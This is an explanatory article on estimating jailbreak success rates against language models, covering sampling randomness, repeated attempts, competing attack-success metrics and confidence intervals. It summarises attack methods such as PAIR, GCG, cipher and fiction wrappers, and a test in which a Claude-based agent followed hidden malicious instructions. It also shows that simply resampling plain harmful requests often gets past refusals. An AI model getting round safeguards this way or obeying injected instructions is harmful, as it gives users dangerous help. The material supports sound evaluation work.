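# Estimating jailbreak success rates when a model's failures are random

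## Why the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, for example for help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model help with such a request anyway. Some wrap the request in a role-play, others hide it in a cipher, and many just reword it. AI companies and outside researchers test models with jailbreaks to find out how reliably the models refuse. They usually publish the result as an attack success rate, a term used for several different quantities.

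A test starts from a list of harmful requests, called goals. A tester may try one goal in several wordings and many times. An attempt consists of one input, one response and one verdict on whether the attacker succeeded. The verdict comes from a judge, which can be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the response contains "I'm sorry") or a second language model following written instructions. A re-run is an attempt that repeats an earlier input with the same settings.

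Re-running a prompt can be useful because a model doesn't always give the same response to the same input. It can refuse a prompt nine times and answer it in full on the tenth. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, observe that most studies nevertheless analyse one response per prompt, as if it represented all the others.

### How a model draws its words

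A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, set out what happens next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

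$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful prompt with either "Sorry", which starts a refusal, or "Sure", which starts an answer, and "Sorry" scores 4 points higher. Only the gap between the scores matters, so the chance of drawing "Sure" simplifies to $1/(1+e^{4/T})$. At temperature 1, that is 1.8%, or about 1 in 56. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 8 and lowers the chance to about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 2 and raises the chance to 12%. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software handles it separately and always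 takes the highest-scoring token. This method, called greedy decoding, never selects "Sure" here.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common rule, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. In the example at temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 98.2%, so a 95% cutoff would leave it as the only option and reduce the chance of compliance from 1.8% to zero. Two testers who both report "temperature 1" can therefore be measuring different compliance rates if only one of them uses top-p.

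The opening matters because every later token depends on it and because refusals tend to open the same way. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, looked at 91 harmful prompts that the open model Qwen 2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". When they raised the temperature to 2, 43% of the responses departed from the usual opening within four tokens, but about half of those still refused in different words. For prompts from one standard test set that Llama 3.1 8B refused under greedy decoding, the share of sampled responses that were still coherent refusals fell from 99.7% at temperature 1 to 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2.

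Real prompts have far more than two possible openings, and a response can also turn towards or away from helping later on. The chance that a response gives harmful help is the sum of the probabilities of every path of tokens that ends in such help. There are too many paths to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of just 20 tokens. Testers can instead estimate the chance by sampling responses and counting how many give harmful help.

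### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result.

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change the result. In a standard program, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) returns 0.1. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explained why the order changes between identical requests. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums. The usual explanation, that parallel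 processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave exactly the same bits each time. Batch size depends on traffic, so the scores for the same prompt can change slightly from one request to the next.

Such changes usually have no effect on the text. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a change can switch which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 responses about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With replacement routines that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines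 are slower. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them, even after some tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change greedy outputs, and that the problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering, since an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

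However, a response's wording can change between runs without changing whether the model refuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated greedy runs on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical to the last character, but the refusal verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Even those rates may be too high, because automatic judging sometimes records a change where there was none. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch conditions for three small models, then read 63 responses that the automatic scoring had flagged. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set. That figure is rough because only one person read the responses. There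 is clearer evidence that the changes come from arithmetic that depends on the batch. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 flagged cases, 22 changed label under the standard serving software, and none did with batch-independent arithmetic.

Rounding also affects ordinary sampling at temperatures above 0, because it slightly changes the probabilities that tokens are drawn from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. For a complying opening that comes up 1.8% of the time, the random draw causes far more variation than rounding does.

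### Each attempt as a coin toss

Statistical estimates of jailbreak success start from a simple model in which each attempt is a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a weighted coin. An attempt succeeds with some unknown probability $p$ and fails with probability $1-p$, and no attempt affects any other. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows the idea from reliability engineering, where a tester runs a component repeatedly and counts the breakdowns.

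The success probability $p$ belongs to a particular prompt, on a particular model, under stated settings. Changing the wording, the temperature or the top-p cutoff defines a new $p$. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where $p$ is at or very near 0 or 1 for most prompts. $p$ reflects all the sources of chance described so far, as well as any randomness in the judge's verdicts.

If attempts are independent, a run of refusals doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and the probability of two refusals in a row is $(1-p)^2$. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the model gets each input in a fresh conversation, because answering a question doesn't change the model's weights and each response uses new random draws. Broadwater still calls it a practical approximation, and warns that shared state, temporary server conditions and rate limits can make responses depend on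 each other. When they do, estimates that assume independence understate the uncertainty.

Caching is the crudest way for this to go wrong. If some layer between the tester and the model stores responses and returns the stored copy when the same input arrives again, 100 refusals amount to a single toss. A fixed random seed does much the same. The "random" numbers come from a deterministic formula, and the seed is its starting point, so Hydari and Iqbal show that the same seed under fully matched conditions reproduces the same response token for token. (Servers also cache their intermediate calculations for a prompt. That is harmless here, because the response still comes from a new draw.)

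If the tester repeats a request in the same chat, the earlier refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues, which changes the model's scores. An assistant with a memory feature can also carry information between separate chats. In both cases the model receives a different input, although the tester believes it is unchanged.

The provider can also update the model or the systems around it without telling anyone. If an update cuts $p$ from 0.1 to 0 halfway through a test of 100 attempts, the pooled success rate will be near 0.05, which is wrong for both versions. A tester can at least record the date and stated model version with each attempt and compare the early results with the late ones.

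A real attacker who meets a refusal will often reword the request, dropping what didn't work and building on what nearly did. Each attempt then has its own success probability, which depends on what the attacker learned from earlier attempts. Re-running one fixed prompt only measures how well a model withstands repetition, and an attacker who adapts may succeed much more often.

### How often refusals change in practice

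The most direct measurement comes from Larsen (2026), *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Top-p sampling was off. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance.

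Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed, first among the five responses at each temperature and then among all 20.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
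| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The single-temperature columns fit the coin-toss model best because the settings stay fixed only in those columns. The last column mixes chance with the effect of changing the temperature. It also uses four times as many responses, which alone raises the change rate. A prompt with a 5% chance of success per attempt will be both refused and answered in 23% of five-attempt tests and 64% of twenty-attempt tests, so a change rate means little without the number of attempts.

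Larsen also tested how well a single run can stand in for many, using only Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Pooled over all temperatures, a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. At a fixed temperature, agreement with the majority of five responses was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single run is itself one of the votes that make up the majority. The majority label is also an odd target if the concern is misuse, because a prompt that yields full help in two responses out of five counts as a refusal, while an attacker would consider it a working jailbreak.

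The 24.9% includes mild changes, such as a move from a flat refusal to a hedged, partial answer, which count as much as a move from refusal to full instructions. When Larsen merged partial help with compliance, the average fell to 17.8%, and when he merged it with refusal, it fell to 11.4%. The 11.4% figure is closest to what a jailbreak tester wants to know, which is how often a prompt sometimes gets full help and sometimes doesn't. Larsen also sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses shared a label, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Inconsistent responses to requests for song lyrics are a much smaller safety problem than inconsistent responses to requests about weapons.

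The judges also add noise. On the two models that both judges labelled, they agreed on 89.1% of responses, and counting only those responses cut the change rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing the whole difference to judge error, since the borderline responses that judges disagree on may be exactly the ones a model produces when its behaviour varies between runs. At temperature 0, part of the change certainly comes from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

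Larsen used plain harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, so the study measures how consistently models refuse when no one is trying to jailbreak them. Its models are also small. Howard and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but their largest, Qwen3.8-27B, was no more consistent than the smaller ones. At temperature 2, it kept only 84% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding on one of the three prompt sets, the lowest figure among the seven models. All seven were open models, so neither study covers the large commercial systems.

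The two studies differ on how often refusals change at ordinary temperatures. For prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that at most 1.5% of responses sampled at temperature 1 were no longer refusals on any of their prompt sets. At that rate, five responses per prompt would include a non-refusal for at most 7.5% of prompts, while Larsen reports a changed label for 23.6%. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Howard and colleagues cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, used two labels where Larsen used three, and counted only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, which excludes many of the borderline requests where Larsen saw the most change.

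## Choosing which success rate to estimate

Two testers can report very different attack success rates from the same responses and verdicts. Suppose a tester writes one prompt for each of four goals and sends each prompt ten times. The first prompt succeeds on all ten attempts, the second on five, the third on one and the fourth on none. That makes 16 successes in 40 attempts, or 40%. But three of the four prompts succeeded at least once, which is 75%, and only one succeeded every time, which is 25%. If the tester had made one attempt per goal, the result could have been 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on luck.

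Researchers publish all of these figures as "attack success rate". Despite the name, the rate is usually a share of goals rather than a share of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025). They also found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and that the code released with a paper often leaves out the calculation.

### What each rate measures

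In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of goals and $p_i$ is the probability that the prompt for goal $i$ succeeds. If an attack has several settings, $p_{i,s}$ is that probability under setting $s$.

| Rate | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | successes ÷ attempts | How much of everything sent got harmful help? |
| ASR@1 | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | How often does a single try at a goal succeed? |
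| ASR@k | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$ | On what share of goals does someone with $k$ tries succeed? |
| All-of-k | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k$ | What share of prompts work $k$ times out of $k$? |
| Best single setting | $\max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_{i,s}$ | How well does the attack do once someone has found its best setting? |
| Any setting | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-\prod_s (1-p_{i,s})\right]$ | On what share of goals does at least one setting work, with one try at each? |

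ASR@1 suits a typical user, who asks once and gives up after a refusal. ASR@k suits a persistent attacker, and all-of-k measures how reliable each prompt is. Here $k$ is the number of attempts the attacker makes, which can differ from the number the tester makes. A tester who makes 50 attempts per goal can average the verdicts to estimate ASR@1 more precisely, and use the same data to estimate ASR@k for other values of $k$.

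The share of attempts that succeed estimates ASR@1 only if every goal gets the same number of attempts. Otherwise, goals with more attempts count for more. Organisers of red-teaming competitions, in which people compete to break models, sometimes divide the total number of successful attacks by the total number of attempts, even though participants decide how often to try each target. An attacker who achieves one goal on the first attempt and another on the 99th achieves both goals, but has a success rate of only 2% per attempt.

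### From one attempt to many

The formula for ASR@k comes from the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, which is $(1-p)^k$ if they are independent. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with a success probability $p$ of 1%. An attacker who sends it 90 times has about a 60% chance of at least one success, and one who sends it 400 times has a 98% chance. When the number of attempts $k$ is small, the chance is close to $kp$. For example, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance, and $kp$ is 10%.

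*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for a set of goals, the expected share with at least one success is the average of these probabilities. A tester has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. Averaging the success probabilities first and putting that average into the formula usually gives a higher number, sometimes far higher. The three sets of prompts in this table each have an average success probability of 5%.

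| Set of prompts | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last set, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt, because it either works the first time or never works. In the first set, each repeat has a 5% chance of succeeding on any goal for which all earlier attempts failed.

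In general, spread between prompts can only lower ASR@k for a given average. Raising $p$ from 0 to 10% adds far more to the chance of success within 50 attempts than raising it from 90% to 100%, so a few very vulnerable prompts can't make up for many that never work. Calculating ASR@k from the average $p$ therefore gives an upper limit, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Spread raises the all-of-k rate, however. All-of-10 is about one in ten trillion for the first set and 5% for the last.

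The gap can be just as wide with real data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is a January 2025 post by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's staff tested an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They hid malicious instructions in data the agent would read and counted how often it carried out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. With a 57% chance per attempt, the formula predicts more than 99.99% over 25. The actual rate was probably lower because attacks succeeded much more often on some tasks than others, as CAISI reports, and an attack with almost no chance of working gains little from 24 more tries.

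### Trying several settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the template or the number of rounds, and the published success rate often comes from the best configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this leaves out. They tested two known attacks on 100 goals from the HarmBench test set. One of these attacks, PAIR, uses a second model to reword a request over several rounds. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, PAIR's success rate averaged 40% across nine combinations of template and number of rounds, and the best combination reached 69%. With three rounds per template, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the goals.

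The other attack, which hides requests in a code that the prompt first teaches to the model, was much more sensitive to its settings. Its 36 settings had an average success rate of 16% against the same model. The best setting reached 81%, and each of the 100 goals succeeded under at least one setting. An attacker who picks a setting at random can expect the 16% rate, while the 81% rate applies to one who already knows which setting works best.

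Luck partly inflates the rate for that best setting if the tester chose it using the same goals used to report the rate. Testing it on new goals removes this bias. For the any-setting rate, each extra setting is also an extra attempt, so if responses vary between runs, some of the rise from 81% to 100% could come from repetition alone. Running the best setting 36 times on each goal would show how much.

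Readers can't tell these rates apart by name. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one well-known study that uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, and another that uses it for the success rate of the single best version.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their approach from medical statistics. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages are estimates, calculated from the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know the estimands, the true survival rates among all the patients who might receive each treatment. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment would be unfair, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers often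 make comparisons of this kind.

A tester defines the estimand, the success rate a jailbreak test is meant to estimate, by specifying what counts as success, which population of goals matters, and what conditions and resources the attacker has. Comparing two success rates is meaningful only under two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, means that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, means that each measured rate accurately estimates its estimand. Narrow confidence intervals don't guarantee either condition, since a tester can measure the wrong quantity precisely.

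Measurement can fail because of the judge's errors, which a later section covers, or because of the goals. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They considered only one answer a clear violation, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, whatever the value of $k$.

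Their main case studies concern conceptual coherence. The first examines Generation Exploitation, an attack that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request, after 500 steps of searching. Even a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

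Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using the different strings it produces during its search. Both attacks would then have the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computation, because GCG's search needs many calculations that simple sampling doesn't.

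They then tested how much of the attack's success came from the settings and how much from repetition. Using the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses per request under each setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. On Llama 2 13B Chat, ASR@1 stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the temperature went up and as the cutoffs on unlikely tokens loosened. At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The average hardly changed, but the successes were spread more evenly across requests, which is also the difference between the bottom and top rows of the 5% table.

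Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings raise the success rate only in combination with many attempts. That is true of the 13B model, but on the 7B version ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings also made a single attempt more likely to succeed.

In the last case study, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each method about 50 attempts per goal but the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could therefore come from the extra attempts.

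The 83% figure also has weaknesses. The judge wasn't the one Chu and colleagues used, and the requests include the questionable ones described above. Temperature 2 is also higher than most users would choose, and it can produce garbled text that an automatic judge may mistake for compliance. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. On a single attempt, none of the 50 succeeded. Over 100 attempts, the share that succeeded at least once rose sharply by every measure. It was 50% according to a judge model and about 42% according to one author's informal reading. A simpler judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

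Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of goals with one response each. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When both attacks were allowed five responses per goal, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses alone doesn't explain the reversal. The whole experiment was run only once, on 50 goals, but DeepInception's swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead is too large to attribute to chance.

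### Should a jailbreak have to work every time?

All-of-k rates come from tests of ordinary usefulness. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced one because a company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs, and so succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Over ten runs, this agent is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 6% chance of succeeding every time.

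The choice of success rate can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 completed the most tasks at least once, 93.9%, but completed only 17.6% on all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks on all 20 runs, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-run success rate and second by the share of tasks completed on all 20 runs.

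Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, want to apply the same standard to jailbreaks, so that a prompt that works once in ten attempts no longer counts the same as one that works all ten times. The difference matters because a single success may be the judge's mistake, and a success that no one can repeat is hard for a developer to study or fix. Reliability also matters to some attackers. Someone who sells a jailbreak needs it to work for the buyers, and someone who wants harmful help at every step of a long task needs the model to refuse rarely. If the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, a prompt that works one time in a hundred may be useless.

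However, an attacker who wants one set of instructions needs only one success. Suppose every prompt in a test works 90% of the time. An attacker who tries twice has a 99% chance of success, but the all-of-10 rate, which counts a prompt only if all 10 attempts succeed, is 35%. Requiring success on more attempts would lower it further. A developer who published only the 35% would make a model that is easy to jailbreak look moderately safe.

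The customer service analogy also supports the opposite conclusion once we consider that the model's task is to refuse harmful requests. The chance that it refuses such a request $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, which is 1 minus ASR@k, the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. So a developer who wants refusals to be reliable in the sense that *τ-bench* measures should look at ASR@k.

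ASR@k is therefore the better main measure where one harmful response could do serious damage and attempts are easy to repeat. It assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. A novice who gets ten conflicting sets of technical instructions, one of them correct, may not know which to follow. ASR@k overstates the danger from that person. More careful checking of the responses marked as successes directly addresses false ones, and a genuine success still counts even if it happened only once.

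### What to fix before the first attempt

The tester has to make all these choices before running the test, because someone who has already seen the results can pick, even unintentionally, whichever rate makes the attack or the model look best.

The first step is to choose goals, which need to be requests that the model should refuse. The tester also has to decide whether the result concerns only those goals or a wider population of similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* treats these as separate estimands for AI tests in general. An estimate for the wider population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar ones.

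The tester should next specify the exact wording of every prompt and any rule for changing it between attempts. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ doesn't apply if the wording changes in response to refusals. The tester should also specify the model version, the temperature, the cutoffs on unlikely tokens, the maximum response length and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). If the attack has its own settings, the tester should list the ones to try and say whether the result will be their average success rate, the highest rate among them or the share of goals that at least one of them achieves.

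Commercial systems often have safeguards around the model, such as filters that block suspicious requests or responses. A test with the filters off measures the model's own refusals, and a test with them on measures what a customer could get from the product. Comparing one model's unfiltered results with another's filtered results doesn't show which model is better trained to refuse. Account bans are another safeguard, and they limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

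Testers should choose the number of attempts per goal based on the attacker they have in mind and the precision they need. When they compare attacks, they should use the same number for each. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also trying the plain requests that many times, alongside a single-attempt baseline, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of repetition. With agents, testers also have to restore files, accounts and the rest of the environment between attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas assume earlier attempts haven't changed the conditions for later ones.

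A stopping rule says when to give up on a goal or move on to the next. Stopping at the first success saves money and doesn't affect ASR@k for the full number of attempts allowed, because the goal already counts as a success. But dividing that one success by the number of attempts it took overestimates the success probability on average. For a prompt with a true success probability of 10%, the average estimate is 26%. Adding attempts only for the goals that haven't succeeded yet is also a problem, because it gives those goals a larger $k$ than the rest.

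Evaluators must decide whether a response counts as a success when it merely avoids refusing, when it breaks the developer's policy, or only when it gives correct and usable help. They should also decide how to treat partial answers and whether the judge sees every response or only a selected one. A complete description of the estimand might be "the share of these 200 goals on which at least one of 50 attempts, each in a new conversation at temperature 1 with the product's filters on, produces instructions that an expert would consider usable."

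## Re-running one prompt: what small counts can and cannot show

The simplest experiment is to fix the prompt, the model, its settings and a definition of success, then send the prompt $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The share $c/n$ estimates the prompt's success probability $p$. With 5 or even 20 runs the estimate is rough, but if the runs are independent we can calculate its uncertainty exactly.

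### How often a working prompt goes unnoticed

The chance of getting exactly $c$ successes in $n$ independent runs is

$$P(c) = \binom{n}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{n-c}$$

The factor $p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$ is the chance of one particular sequence of successes and failures, and $\binom{n}{c}$ counts the sequences with $c$ successes. For example, two successes can fall among 20 runs in 190 ways. This formula is the binomial distribution.

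If a prompt works 10% of the time, twenty runs produce two successes on average, but they produce exactly two only 29% of the time. They produce none 12% of the time, one 27%, three 19%, and four or more 13%. Several careful testers could therefore run the same prompt twenty times each and report success rates of 0%, 5%, 15% and 20%.

When $c$ is zero, the formula shrinks to $(1-p)^n$, which is the chance that the tester never sees the jailbreak work:

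| Success probability | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Five runs miss a prompt that works one time in ten more often than they catch it. Twenty runs usually miss one that works one time in a hundred. Five refusals in a row are good evidence against a prompt that works half the time, and that's about all. (Long runs of refusals support much stronger claims, which the next section covers.)

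### What a handful of runs establishes

One success proves that the failure is possible, however many refusals come before or after it, as long as someone has confirmed that the response contains harmful help. But one success in a single run is weak evidence of how often the prompt works. A prompt with a $p$ of 5% would succeed in a single run one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is only 5%.

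Repeated successes raise the lower bound quickly. The chance of $n$ successes in $n$ runs is $p^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/n}$. After 5 successes in 5 runs, the bound is 55%, so the tester can conclude that the prompt works more often than not.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, put the minimum for that conclusion at six. They audited jailbreak defences, some of which send a model several altered copies of a prompt and take a majority vote. They use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. This lowers the bound for 5 out of 5 to 48%. Either interval is legitimate, but the tester should pick one before seeing the result.

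A small number of runs gives a poor estimate of a prompt's success rate. Five runs can only give 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so the estimate for a prompt that works 10% of the time is always off by at least 10 percentage points.

Small counts also can't reliably rank prompts. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts that each work exactly 10% of the time, and runs each one five times. On average, 59 will never succeed, 33 will succeed once, 7 twice and about one three times or more. The tester might well publish the top prompt as a jailbreak with a 60% success rate and discard 59 others that are just as good. Small counts can also hide real differences. If one prompt works 30% of the time and another 10%, and each is run five times, the better one will have more successes only 66% of the time. They will tie 24% of the time, and the worse one will have more successes the remaining 10%.

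Larsen nevertheless recommends at least three runs per prompt. In the Llama 3.1 8B data, the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 for 95.1% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for a single run and 97.8% for ten. Three runs may be enough to find a model's usual response, but they often miss unusual ones. A prompt that works 10% of the time gets a majority of refusals in 97% of three-run tests and no successes in 73%.

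Selection causes a similar problem in another of Larsen's results. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one full answer in 20 responses, the median number of queries an attacker should expect to need was two. But this group leaves out most of the combinations that rarely work. A combination with a $p$ of 1% has an 18% chance of being included. If it is, its observed rate is at least 5%, so it appears to need an average of 20 queries or fewer when the true average is 100.

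### Four intervals for two successes in 20

Suppose a prompt succeeds twice in 20 runs. The estimated success rate is 10%, and the tester wants a 95% confidence interval around it. If many testers repeated the experiment and each computed an interval using the same method, 95% of the intervals should contain the true success rate $p$. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be well below 95%.

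The textbook method is the Wald interval. Over many repetitions, the observed share of successes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $n$ is large, the share follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, and it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$ 95% of the time. The tester doesn't know $p$, so the Wald method substitutes the observed share, $\hat p$:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

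For 2 successes in 20 runs, this gives 10% ± 13%, or −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The more serious problem is that the observed share determines the interval's width as well as its centre, so a tester who happens to see too few successes gets an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Cutting the interval off at zero wouldn't fix this. With no successes, the interval is 0% ± 0%, which would mean complete certainty, even after a single run.

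The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It considers every possible value of $p$, works out the standard deviation for that value, and keeps the value if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations. If $p$ were 30%, the standard deviation over 20 runs would be 10.2 percentage points. The observed 10% is 20 points away, or 1.95 standard deviations, so 30% just stays in. At 31% the distance is 2.03, so 31% is out. Solving for the two cut-off points gives

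$$\frac{c + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{c(n-c)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 2 successes in 20 runs, the interval is 2.8% to 30.1%. It extends much further above 10% than below it, as it should, because a rate can't fall below zero. The interval also keeps a sensible width when there are no successes.

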